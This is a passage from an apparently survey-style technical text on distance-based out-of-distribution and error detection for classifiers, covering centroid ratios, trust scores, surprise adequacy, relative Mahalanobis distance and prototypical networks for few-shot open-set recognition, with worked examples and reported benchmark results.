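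| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Plan consistency | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

For X-VLA, the smaller of the two models, the distance gave less accurate alarms than plan consistency but a better time score, and combining the two gave the best time score. For π0.5, the distance was worse than plan consistency on both measures, and adding it to plan consistency slightly lowered performance. Results varied widely across six tasks with real robots. With X-VLA, the distance scored 0.98 on a mixer task, but with π0.5 it scored only 0.62 on a kitchen task, where plan consistency scored 0.99.

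The detector adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to a planning step of 77 to 136 milliseconds. Keeping this delay short matters because slowness can lead a robot into unfamiliar situations. The detector also has the same limits as other distance scores. An unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure, and a robot that confidently stops halfway or ignores its instruction may produce features and plans that look normal.

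## Centroid ratios and other relative distances

An input can be close to a centroid without belonging to any known class. In Park and colleagues' example, the feature vector of a fox falls between those of cats and dogs. Relative scores, which compare several distances, detect such inputs well, but some discard the information needed to detect an input far from all the training data.

### The geometry of the centroid ratio

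The centroid ratio divides the distance to the nearest centroid by the distance to the second nearest:

ρ(x) = d₁(x) / d₂(x).

The centroid ratio is 0 at a centroid and 1 where the two nearest centroids are equally close. A detector flags inputs whose ratio exceeds a cut-off r between 0 and 1. Multiplying every feature by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

Suppose there are two classes with centroids A at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), and the cut-off is 0.5. The detector then accepts an input near A if its distance to A is at most half its distance to B. On the line through the centroids, the accepted stretch reaches 3.33 towards B, because 3.33/6.67 = 0.5, and 10 in the opposite direction, because 10/20 = 0.5. In any number of dimensions, the accepted region is a ball with this stretch as its diameter. Its centre is at (−3.33, 0) and its radius is 6.67, so A lies well off centre.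 For centroids a distance D apart, the ball reaches

- rD/(1 + r) towards the other centroid
- rD/(1 − r) away from it.

Raising the cut-off to 0.9 extends the ball only to 4.74 towards B but to 90 on the far side.

Neither expression includes the spread of the class. If every training example of A lies within 1 of the centroid, an input at (−9, 0) is at least nine times as far from it as any of them. The detector still accepts the input, because its ratio is 9/19 = 0.47. The opposite error occurs when two classes are similar. If the centroids are only 1 apart, the ball extends 0.33 towards B and 1 away from it, so the detector flags many ordinary members of A.

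The ratio does flag inputs extremely far from the data. By the triangle inequality, d₂ is at most d₁ + D, where D is the distance between the input's two nearest centroids, so the ratio is at least d₁/(d₁ + D). With D = 10, an input 1,000 away from A has a ratio of at least 1,000/1,010 = 0.99, whereas softmax confidence can approach 100% there. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore rejects every input more than D from its nearest centroid. This limit depends on the spacing between classes, so it is reasonable only if the spread within classes is of a similar size.

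In a high-dimensional feature space, even ordinary inputs have ratios close to 1. Suppose classes A and B each have 512 independent features with variance 1, and their centroids are 10 apart. A typical member of A is about √512 ≈ 22.6 from A's centroid and √(512 + 100) ≈ 24.7 from B's. The ratio of these distances is 0.91, although the classes hardly overlap. An input with the same variation that lies halfway between the centroids has a ratio of 1. The ratio can still separate these two inputs, but a cut-off of 0.5 would flag every input, so the cut-off has to be chosen using validation data.

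### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

The midpoint between two centroids has a ratio of 1 no matter how many training examples lie there. If two equally common classes have a single feature, a standard deviation of 1 and centroids 2 apart, the density is 0.242 at the midpoint and 0.226 at each centroid, so the data are densest where the ratio is highest. A cut-off of 0.5 flags the middle third of the gap, which contains about 16% of the in-distribution data. Collecting more training examples would not reduce this share.

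Of the three questions about an uncertain prediction, the centroid ratio therefore mainly addresses whether the input is ambiguous between known classes. It detects unfamiliar inputs only if they fall between classes, as the fox does, or lie very far out. If the fox and a photograph of a cat and a dog side by side both have feature vectors in the gap, the ratio cannot distinguish them. It also does not directly indicate whether the prediction is wrong, because the formula does not contain the prediction. In the first example, an input at (2, 0) has a ratio of 0.25 whether the classifier labels it A or B.

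### Related scores far from the data

The trust score does use the prediction. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

ξ(x) = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class),

where the distance to a class runs to its nearest training example after the removal of outliers. A high score supports the prediction. With one training example at each centroid, the input at (2, 0) scores 8/2 = 4 if the classifier predicts A and 2/8 = 0.25 if it predicts B. Jiang and colleagues note that distances to centroids can replace distances to neighbours. In that case, the trust score is simply 1/ρ whenever the classifier predicts the class with the nearest centroid.

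Distance-based surprise adequacy has a different denominator. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, define it as

DSA(x) = ‖f − f_a‖ / ‖f_a − f_b‖.

Here f is the input's feature vector and f_a is the nearest training example that the network assigns to the same class as the input. The vector f_b is the training example closest to f_a among those that the network assigns to other classes. The denominator is the distance between two training examples, so it stays the same when the input moves away from both.

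A third score weights the labels of the k nearest training examples by proximity. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, compute

D(x) = Σ_same e^(−‖f − f_j‖) / Σ_all e^(−‖f − f_j‖).

The denominator sums over all k neighbours, and the numerator sums over only those whose label matches the prediction. A score of 1 means full confidence.

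The table compares the scores when the only training examples are A at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), the classifier predicts A for every input shown, and k = 2.

| Input | Centroid ratio | Trust score | Surprise adequacy | Neighbour-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), close to A | 0.11 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9997 |
| (5, 0), the midpoint | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−9, 0) | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.99995 |
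| (−1000, 0) | 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.99995 |
| Values that signal uncertainty | Near 1 | Near 1 or lower | High | Low |

Far from the data, the centroid ratio and the trust score return to the value they have at the midpoint, so neither can separate an extremely distant input from an ambiguous one. Surprise adequacy keeps growing. In this example, it measures distance from the predicted class divided by the gap between the classes. Kim and colleagues present it as a measure of closeness to the class boundary, but the midpoint scores lower than the input at (−9, 0).

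The neighbour-weighted score is as high at (−1000, 0) as at (−9, 0) because it depends only on differences between distances. If a neighbour with the predicted label is 1 away and one with another label is 2 away, the score is 0.73. At distances of 101 and 102 it is still 0.73, because the common factor e^(−100) cancels, as the shared squared term does in the softmax. If all k neighbours have the predicted label, the score is exactly 1 at any distance. It therefore has the same weakness as Deep k-NN, even though it is computed from distances.

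### The trust score's filter, guarantee and tests

If someone has labelled a picture of a dog as a cat, every dog near it in feature space appears close to the cat class. Jiang and colleagues therefore filter each class before computing trust scores. They measure the distance from every training example to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class and discard the fraction α with the largest distances. The mislabelled dog would be far from the other examples labelled as cats, so the filter would probably remove it. They fixed k at 10 and chose α by cross-validation, which tries each value on held-out parts of the training data.

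Their main theorem compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for an input. They assume that if an input is closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another by a sufficient ratio, the closer class is also more probable. With enough training data, the classifier then disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier when the trust score is sufficiently far below 1, and agrees with it when the score is sufficiently far above 1.

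A prediction can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. If inputs at some point are cats 51% of the time, even the best classifier is wrong there 49% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in more general terms. The theorem also relies heavily on its assumption, which already links relative distance to the label. Because the label probabilities cover only the known classes, the theorem gives no guarantee for inputs such as the fox.

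High dimensions weaken the guarantee further, as they do for k-NN distance. The error bound for the estimated dense region contains the term n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training examples and D is the number of features. This term is 0.99 for 50,000 examples and 512 features. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the data lie on or near a surface with a smaller dimension d, as deep features may, d can replace D in the bound without any change to the procedure.

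Their experiments test the detection of wrong predictions, not OOD inputs. They trained neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions on five small UCI datasets, ranked the test examples by each score, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the examples above each percentile. The trust score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence. It also did better than a nearest-neighbour ratio, which divides the distance to the closest class by the distance to the second-closest class and ignores the prediction. Of the baselines they tested, this ratio is the most similar to the centroid ratio. Its worse results suggest that disagreement between the prediction and the neighbours helps identify errors. The trust score's advantage over confidence shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

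On images, the trust score mostly lost its advantage over confidence. Jiang and colleagues used trained networks with accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN, 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. They skipped the filter and tried both full feature vectors and vectors reduced to the 20 directions of greatest variation. They conclude that the trust score may offer little or no improvement over confidence on high-dimensional data, and call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Changing the layer or the filter made little difference.

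In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that the trust score's fixed formula is too rigid. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds the K nearest neighbours in every class and converts each distance into a similarity, e^(−distance). A small network then learns from validation data how to combine these similarities with the classifier's output. On Adult, a tabular dataset, the classifier's output alone predicted errors better than the trust score or the neighbours alone. Xiong and colleagues report that NeighborAgg improved AUROC on tabular data by an average of 2% over other methods.

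NeighborAgg does not keep the trust score's behaviour far from the data. All the similarities approach 0 there, so the combined score depends only on the classifier's output, which may be overconfident. This matters little for predicting errors on ordinary test data, the method's purpose, but makes NeighborAgg less suitable for detecting far-OOD inputs.

### Surprise adequacy in tests

Kim and colleagues developed surprise adequacy for software testing. In their view, a good test set should range from inputs that resemble the training data to inputs that differ strongly from it, and surprise adequacy measures where each input falls in that range. They also defined a likelihood-based version that applies KDE to network activations. The distance-based version needs classes, so they could not use it on networks that predict a car's steering angle.

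Distance-based surprise adequacy was tested as a detector of unusual inputs by altering the 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five adversarial attacks. For each attack, a logistic regression was trained on the scores of 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images and tested on the rest. When the scores were computed from the activations of the whole network, AUROCs were 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10.

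The choice of layer had a large effect. On CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer worked best against three of the five attacks, with an AUROC of 94.53% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Against FGSM, a simpler attack, the same layer reached only 70.35%, while an earlier layer reached 83.25%. Someone who does not know which unusual inputs to expect cannot choose the best layer for each.

A relative distance can detect altered images that a density score misses. At the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, the likelihood-based score had an AUROC of 37.96% against Carlini-Wagner images, so the altered digits tended to lie in denser regions than the originals. The distance-based score reached 99.10% on the same layer.

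In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) repeated part of this work with their own MNIST network, trained 100 times from different random starting points. They tested it on images altered by FGSM and on images with more realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast or added objects.

| Mean AUROC over 100 networks | FGSM images | Corrupted images |
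|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 97.1% | 83.5% |
| Likelihood-based surprise adequacy | 92.4% | 77.9% |

The replication supports the original finding on adversarial digits and shows that realistic corruptions are harder to detect. The distance-based results varied less between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.8 points on FGSM images and 0.3 on corrupted ones, compared with 1.4 and 0.8 for the likelihood-based version. Weiss and colleagues reduced the time to score 10,000 images on a laptop from 284 seconds to 13. Keeping only a random third of the training examples lowered the AUROC on FGSM images by less than one point.

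Neither study tested classes missing from the training data. Corrupting an image of a 7 does not change its class, and most adversarial images look almost unchanged to a person. The results show that surprise adequacy detects unusual activations, but they provide little evidence that it can distinguish new classes from known ones.

Comparisons with softmax confidence are less favourable. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) sorted test inputs by each score and measured how early the misclassified ones appeared. They used ordinary and corrupted versions of three image datasets and one dataset of film reviews. Softmax confidence beat distance-based surprise adequacy on all eight test sets, by 0.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Scoring an MNIST test set took about one second with softmax confidence and 1,060 seconds with the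 distance-based score.

Surprise adequacy did better when Weiss and Tonella used it to choose new examples for labelling and retraining. For corrupted film reviews, it was clearly more useful than DeepGini, a score computed from the softmax probabilities. Unfamiliar inputs may be worth adding to the training set even if the network classifies them correctly, so a score that is poor at finding errors can still be good for choosing training data.

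### Neighbour weights and the need for special training

Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested their neighbour-weighted score for predicting errors and for detecting OOD images. In the OOD tests, they trained on either SVHN (house numbers) or STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and used the other as the OOD data. The baseline was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally probable.

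They trained the network in three ways. The first was ordinary training, and the second added a loss that pulls feature vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes at least 25 apart. The third was adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to increase its error.

| AUROC, in % | STL-10 network, entropy | STL-10 network, neighbour weights | SVHN network, entropy | SVHN network, neighbour weights |
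|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0 | 79.8 | 91.7 | 90.4 |
| Distance loss | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 90.1 | 99.2 | 99.6 |

With ordinary training, the neighbour-weighted score did slightly worse than entropy in both tests. It did better after either change to the training, but those changes also improved entropy. On the SVHN network, adversarial training raised entropy's AUROC by 7.5 points, and switching from entropy to neighbour weights added another 0.4.

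The error tests had similar results. With ordinary training, the neighbour-weighted score had a lower AUROC than entropy on CIFAR-100 (78.9% against 83.3%), a slightly lower one on STL-10 and the same one on SVHN. With the distance loss, its AUROC was higher than entropy's on all three. The score could also benefit from another network's features. In a test with pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, ordinary networks had an AUROC of 77.5% with their own features and 87.6% with features from a network trained with the distance loss. The formula thus contributes less than the arrangement of the classes in feature space.

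### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for variation that has nothing to do with the classes. Ren and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to improve near-OOD detection, according to *MahaVar*. The method fits one additional Gaussian to all the training feature vectors, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it:

d_R(x) = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c) − (f − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (f − μ₀).

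Here μ₀ and S₀ are the mean and covariance matrix of the whole training set. Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, this is a log-likelihood ratio between the nearest class and a background model.

The two terms cancel in every direction in which the classes do not differ. Suppose two equally common classes have centroids at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and each feature has a variance of 1 within each class. The whole training set has its mean at (0, 0). Its variance is 101 in the first direction, which includes the spread between the centroids, but still 1 in the second. For an input at (a, b), the relative distance is

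(|a| − 10)² + b² − (a²/101 + b²) = (|a| − 10)² − a²/101.

The second feature, b, has disappeared.

| Input | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), a typical member | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0), the midpoint | 100 | 100 |
| (100, 0) | 8,100 | 8,001 |
| (10, 50) | 2,500 | −1 |

This cancellation removes noise that can hide a near-OOD input. Suppose there are 511 features like the second one. For ordinary inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance then averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An input at 5 in the first direction is five standard deviations from the nearest centroid, yet its squared distance is only about 25 + 511 = 536. That is less than one standard deviation above average, so plain Mahalanobis distance would almost certainly miss it. Its relative distance is 24.8, which is easy to detect because ordinary inputs average 0 with a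 standard deviation of 1.4.

The blind spot has the same cause. The input at (10, 50) is fifty standard deviations from both centroids in the second direction, but its relative distance is the same as a typical member's. Relative Mahalanobis distance does flag the input at (100, 0), because it keeps the squared term in directions that separate the classes, whereas the softmax loses that term in every direction.

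The cancellation is only partial in directions where the centroids differ. Let the variance of the centroids along some direction be b times the variance within the classes. A large deviation of u within-class standard deviations then adds about u²·b/(1 + b) to the relative distance. This is 99% of u² for b = 100, half for b = 1 and zero for b = 0. With ten classes and 512 features, the cancellation is complete in at least 503 directions. With a thousand classes and 768 features, the centroids may differ in every direction, which would make the blind spot less severe.

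### Scores that use every centroid

The centroid ratio uses only two centroids. *NCDD* (Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the distances to all of them to detect disease in images of the digestive tract. The networks learn to classify only healthy anatomical landmarks, and images of abnormalities or treatment serve as OOD data. These images are near-OOD because, for example, an inflamed oesophagus looks much like a healthy one.

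The nearest-centroid distance deficit is

NCDD(x) = α · (sum of the distances to all other centroids) − β · (distance to the nearest centroid),

and a low value marks an input as OOD. The weights α and β increase with the logarithm of the feature vector's total activation, and each has an adjustable offset. Pokhrel and colleagues tuned the offsets on healthy images that they had altered with random rectangles and noise, so they needed no images of disease.

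They tested four networks on two collections. Kvasirv2 has three healthy classes, and GastroVision has eleven.

| AUROC, in % | Kvasirv2, softmax | Kvasirv2, k-NN | Kvasirv2, NCDD | GastroVision, softmax | GastroVision, k-NN | GastroVision, NCDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.57 | 86.59 | 85.68 | 69.82 | 71.37 | 79.10 |
| ViT | 85.93 | 90.74 | 91.61 | 75.08 | 78.43 | 83.95 |
| DeiT | 74.57 | 82.90 | 87.09 | 69.53 | 85.69 | 85.37 |
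| MLP-Mixer | 78.66 | 88.77 | 92.44 | 72.35 | 78.71 | 80.93 |

NCDD had the highest AUROC of the ten tested methods in six of the eight combinations, and it missed the fewest OOD images in all eight. With the ViT on GastroVision, it missed 55.63% of them, compared with 80.87% for k-NN. The tests did not include Mahalanobis distance, the most natural method to compare with NCDD.

Using all the centroids accounts for only a small part of this performance. For ResNet-18 on Kvasirv2, the distance to the nearest centroid alone missed 33.50% of OOD images. Subtracting it from the summed distances to the other centroids, without weights, lowered the miss rate to 32.42%, and adding the weights lowered it to 30.86%. The unweighted difference therefore missed fewer OOD images than the nearest distance alone, although Pokhrel and colleagues write that the nearest distance works better.

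The same experiment casts doubt on their explanation that OOD inputs are about equally far from every centroid. OOD images were on average 0.64 from the nearest centroid and about 2.68 from each of the other two (5.36 in total), so they were roughly four times closer to one class than to the others. For healthy images, the averages were 0.16 and 2.91. The two groups therefore differ mainly in their distance to the nearest centroid, which is four times larger for OOD images. Their distances to the other centroids differ by only 8%.

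NCDD can also fail badly on inputs far from the data. If an input is a large distance R from all three centroids, the unweighted score is about 2R − R = R, which grows with distance. An input 100 from each centroid scores 100, whereas healthy images average 5.66, so the detector would accept it as healthy. Each additional class adds another R to the score, which makes the problem worse. The weights do not prevent this, because they also increase with the activations. Unfamiliar images often produce weak activations, which may be why the flaw did not appear in the tests, but a very bright or corrupted image could behave differently.

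*MahaVar* uses the variance of the squared Mahalanobis distances across the classes. An in-distribution input should be close to one centroid and far from the rest, which gives a high variance. If the squared distance is a for the nearest of C classes and b for all the others, the variance is

(C − 1)/C² · (b − a)².

With ten classes, a = 1 and b = 11, the variance is 9. For an OOD input with a = 8 and b = 11, it is 0.81. *MahaVar* computes the distances on feature vectors scaled to length 1, as in Mahalanobis++, and combines their variance with the distance to the nearest centroid.

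Unlike the centroid ratio, the variance does not flag an input that is equally close to two centroids, such as a dog that resembles two breeds equally. If an input has a squared distance of 1 from two of the ten centroids and 11 from the other eight, its ratio is 1, the most uncertain value possible. Its variance is 16, higher than the 9 it would have if only one centroid were close. This helps with OOD detection, but it means the variance cannot warn that the label is uncertain.

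The variance also contains information very similar to that in the classifier's logits. The term that cancels in the softmax also drops out of the variance. For equally common classes in the Gaussian model, this leaves

Var_c(d_c²) = 4 · Var_c(logit_c).

Adding the variance to the nearest distance therefore resembles Park and colleagues' combination of k-NN distance with an energy score. The variance alone would be a poor sign of distance from the data, for the same reason that softmax confidence is.

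The theoretical argument in *MahaVar* assumes an idealised form of neural collapse, in which all centroids are the same distance K apart and every in-distribution input lies within ε of its own centroid, with ε less than K/2. If ε is small, an in-distribution input must be much closer to its own centroid than to the others, so the variance of its distances must be high. The guarantee becomes weak as ε approaches K/2, because an in-distribution input can then lie almost halfway between two centroids.

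A thousand class centroids can be equally far apart only if there are at least 999 features. ViT-B has 768, and the variance separates in-distribution from OOD images less clearly on this network. The formula also suggests that a single close centroid affects the variance less when there are many classes. For a = 1 and b = 11, it contributes a variance of 9 with ten classes but only 0.1 with a thousand, so ordinary differences among the other 999 distances can easily contribute more.

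In tests on the OpenOOD collections, *MahaVar* reports better results than all other Mahalanobis-based scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but claims the best results of any tested method only on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is an average over ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B, so it does not show how much the variance helps on each network.

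## Prototypes in few-shot learning

The centroids in the last two sections usually average hundreds or thousands of examples from classes the network trained on. Few-shot learning computes centroids, called prototypes, for classes the network has never seen, using as few as one example each. These prototypes show how distances behave when data are scarce and what is needed to add a new class to a classifier.

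### Support sets, queries and episodes

A few-shot task consists of a support set, which has a few labelled examples of each class, and queries, which are the inputs to classify. A 5-way 1-shot task has five classes with one support example each. For example, the support set might be one photograph of each of five bird species, and the queries would be other, unlabelled photographs of those species. A deep network retrained on five photographs would severely overfit, so researchers first train it on other classes, hoping its features will also separate the new ones.

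Training consists of episodes that imitate the test. Each episode picks a few training classes at random, draws support examples from each, and uses other images of the same classes as queries. The network's weights are then adjusted to reduce its errors on the queries. Because the classes differ between episodes, the network has to learn features that separate classes in general and cannot learn one fixed output per class.

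### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, classify each query by its distance to the class means. A training episode has four steps:

1. Compute the feature vector f(x_i) of every support example.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get its prototype c_k, the centroid of its support examples.
3. Compute each query's squared Euclidean distance to every prototype and apply a softmax to the negative distances:

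   P(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖f(x) − c_j‖²).

4. Take −log P for the query's true class as the loss, and adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce it.

If a query's squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 3 and 4, the softmax gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. On a new task, the network runs only the first three steps, and its weights stay fixed.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 20 of which they kept for testing. On 5-way Omniglot tasks, accuracy was 98.8% with one support example per class and 99.7% with five. The photographs were much harder:

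| Accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, in % | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on an ordinary classifier's features | 28.86 | 49.79 |
| Matching networks | 43.40 | 51.09 |
| A second network trained to update the classifier | 43.44 | 60.60 |
| Prototypical networks | 49.42 | 68.20 |

Random guessing would give 20%. The figures date from 2017 and come from a small network. *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* (Jeong, Choi and Kim, 2021) reports 64.01% and 80.09% for prototypical networks that use a larger network, first trained as an ordinary classifier. Matching networks, an earlier method that introduced training by episodes, weight each support example by its similarity to the query. With one example per class, the prototype is that example, so the two methods are equivalent if they use the same distance.

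### Squared Euclidean or cosine distance

With five support examples and otherwise identical training, Snell and colleagues measured 68.20% accuracy for squared Euclidean distance and 51.48% for cosine distance. They suggest that the mean is the wrong summary for cosine distance. The mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total squared Euclidean distance to them. The same holds for the other measures in a family called Bregman divergences, which does not include cosine distance. For example, the mean of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points almost the same way as the longer vector. Its cosine distances to the two vectors are 0.005 and 0.90, a total of 0.905, whereas the total for (1, 1) is 0.59.

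This cannot be the whole explanation, because Euclidean distance also gave higher accuracy with one support example (49.17% against 43.63%), where there is nothing to average. Cosine distance may also have done worse because it never exceeds 2. In an episode with 20 classes, the softmax probability can then be at most 1/(1 + 19·e^(−2)) = 28%, so the loss stays high even when the classes are perfectly separated. Multiplying the distances by a constant would remove this limit. The result therefore does not count against the normalised feature vectors that helped k-NN and Mahalanobis distance detect OOD inputs.

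### The older nearest-class-mean classifier

Nearest-mean classification predates prototypical networks. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) wanted a classifier that could add new classes with almost no extra computation. In *Distance-Based Image Classification*, they learned a distance measure suited to class means and tested it on over a million ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes. The nearest-class-mean classifier compared favourably with k-NN, although k-NN can represent more complicated class shapes. It also performed almost as well as linear support vector machines, which separate classes with flat boundaries.

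Mensink and colleagues rescaled fixed image features with a linear transformation and assumed that each new class would have many examples. Snell and colleagues replaced the linear transformation with a deep network and trained it over episodes, so that a few examples would be enough. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, learn the prototypes during training instead of using class means. These prototypes can serve as reference points for the training data, but a class added later has no learned prototype, though its mean can still be computed.

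### Confident labels far from every prototype

Prototypical networks and centroid scores both use distances to class means. A centroid score uses the distance to the nearest mean, while the softmax in a prototypical network uses only the differences between distances. Squared distances of 101, 103 and 104 therefore give the same loss as 1, 3 and 4. Training directly rewards placing a query closer to its own prototype than to the others, but not reducing its distance to that prototype as such, so a query far from every prototype can still get a confident label.

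Training does indirectly limit the spread within classes. If a feature varies from image to image regardless of class, prototypes made from single examples differ in that feature by chance. This disturbs the comparison of distances, so the loss favours features without such variation. With more support examples, the chance differences average out and this effect weakens. As expected, Cao, Law and Fidler (2019) found in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* that the more support examples they used in training, the smaller the between-class variance was relative to the within-class variance, on all three datasets they tried.

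Jeong and colleagues compared softmax probabilities with distances to prototypes for detecting queries from unknown classes in a prototypical network. They used tieredImageNet, a larger ImageNet subset than miniImageNet, with five known and five unknown classes per task. The predicted class's probability detected unknown classes with an AUROC of 60.73% with one support example and 64.96% with five. The distance to the predicted class's prototype reached 72.40% and 79.22%. They plausibly attribute the gap to the softmax's loss of absolute distance, since both tests used the same features and prototypes.

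### Sampling error

A prototype made from few examples lies some way from the true class mean, and this error lengthens the distances. Suppose the features of a class have mean μ and independent noise of variance σ² in each of m directions. A query from the class deviates from μ by σ² per direction on average. The mean of n support examples deviates by σ²/n, and the two deviations are independent, so their variances add. The expected squared distance from the query to the prototype is therefore

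E‖f(x) − c‖² = m·σ²·(1 + 1/n).

The factor is 2 for one example, 1.2 for five and close to 1 for hundreds. With Gaussian noise, 512 features and σ = 1, the numbers are as follows:

| Support examples | Expected squared distance | Threshold that accepts 95% of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,131 |
| 5 | 614 | 679 |
| 20 | 538 | 594 |
| Very many | 512 | 566 |

A threshold set for one number of examples per class fails for another. The threshold for five examples, 679, flags nearly every member of a class with one example, because their squared distances average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 64. Using the one-example threshold of 1,131 with five examples makes the detector much less sensitive to unknown classes. With the correct threshold, the detector is more likely than not to flag an unknown class once its mean lies about 8 from that of the known class. With the one-example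 threshold, the distance has to be about 23.

Dividing each squared distance by 1 + 1/n puts all the rows on the same scale. The correction is exact only on average, because all queries of a class share the same prototype and therefore its error. In 512 directions, the size of this error hardly varies. If the features vary in only ten directions, the squared error of a one-example prototype averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4.5, so a class with an untypical support example will still produce too many false alarms. Real features also have unequal noise in different directions. The expected squared distance is then still 1 + 1/n times the total variance, but individual squared distances vary more.

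Cao and colleagues derive the same factor in a bound on how much the difference between a query's squared distances to two prototypes varies. It enters their guarantee for classification accuracy, which therefore improves quickly over the first few examples and then levels off. They also found that networks adapt to the number of examples used in training:

| Accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, in % | Tested with one example | Tested with ten examples |
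|---|---|---|
| Trained with one example | 48.89 | 68.90 |
| Trained with ten examples | 39.99 | 72.47 |
| Trained with five, then transformed | 50.22 | 73.29 |

The last row shows their remedy. After training, they keep 60 directions of feature space in which the class means vary a lot but members of the same class vary little. One network then does well with either number of examples. They measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the transformation also helps detect unknown classes. It could hurt, because it discards directions in which an OOD input might stand out.

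### Rejecting unknown classes

In few-shot open-set recognition, some queries come from classes outside the support set, and the network has to reject these and label the rest. The queries it should reject are usually near-OOD, because the known and unknown classes come from the same image collection.

*Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2020) introduces PEELER, a method that draws ten classes per training episode but provides support examples for only five. For queries from the other five, an additional loss pushes the class probabilities towards being equal. PEELER also replaces Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance that has a separate variance for each feature in each class. One to five examples are too few to estimate these variances directly, so a second network predicts them from the support examples.

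On miniImageNet, PEELER reached an AUROC of 61.66% with one support example and 69.85% with five, compared with 58.94% and 66.00% for plain prototypical networks. The additional loss accounts for most of the gain. On its own, the class-specific distance changed the AUROC by −0.3 and +0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Snell and colleagues had also found no benefit from learning a variance per feature and class, although they tested only classification.

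PEELER's additional loss acts on probabilities, but Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a problem that requires an absolute distance. The task was to find the frames of a video that do not show a certain object, given one to three frames labelled as showing it. The softmax would always return 100% because there is only one class, so they thresholded the Mahalanobis distance instead. With one labelled frame, the method misclassified an average of 5.9 frames per category, compared with 11.1 for an earlier method that also needed labelled frames without the object.

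Jeong and colleagues object that a detector trained on stand-in unknown classes depends on how closely they resemble the real unknown classes. In their tests, training on stand-ins similar to the known classes gave different results from training on dissimilar ones. Liu and colleagues had found that the number of unknown classes per episode made little difference, but they did not vary how similar the unknown classes were to the known ones.

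Jeong and colleagues propose an alternative, SnaTCHer, that needs no unknown classes in training. It builds on few-shot methods that adjust all the prototypes of a task together to make them easier to tell apart. SnaTCHer replaces the prototype nearest to the query with the query's feature vector, then applies the same adjustment to the original and altered sets. The score is the sum of the distances between corresponding prototypes in the two adjusted sets. A query that belongs to the class should change the adjusted prototypes little, while an unknown one may change all of them. Without the adjustment, only the replaced prototype differs, so the score is the query's distance to it.

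The table gives AUROCs from Jeong and colleagues, who ran all the methods on the same kind of network. The SnaTCHer row uses FEAT, which adjusts the prototypes with an attention layer.

| AUROC, in % | miniImageNet, one example | miniImageNet, five | tieredImageNet, one example | tieredImageNet, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, softmax probability | 51.81 | 60.39 | 60.73 | 64.96 |
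| PEELER | 60.57 | 67.35 | 65.20 | 73.27 |
| Prototypical network, distance | not reported | not reported | 72.40 | 79.22 |
| SnaTCHer | 68.27 | 77.42 | 74.28 | 82.02 |

On tieredImageNet, plain distance to the prototype beat PEELER by six to seven points, and SnaTCHer added only another two to three. Most of SnaTCHer's lead over the softmax thus comes from using a distance. The results also depend on how much the unknown classes differ from the known ones. The best version of SnaTCHer reached 91.83% with five examples when the known classes came from tieredImageNet and the unknown ones from a collection of bird photographs, but 72.04% when both were bird species.

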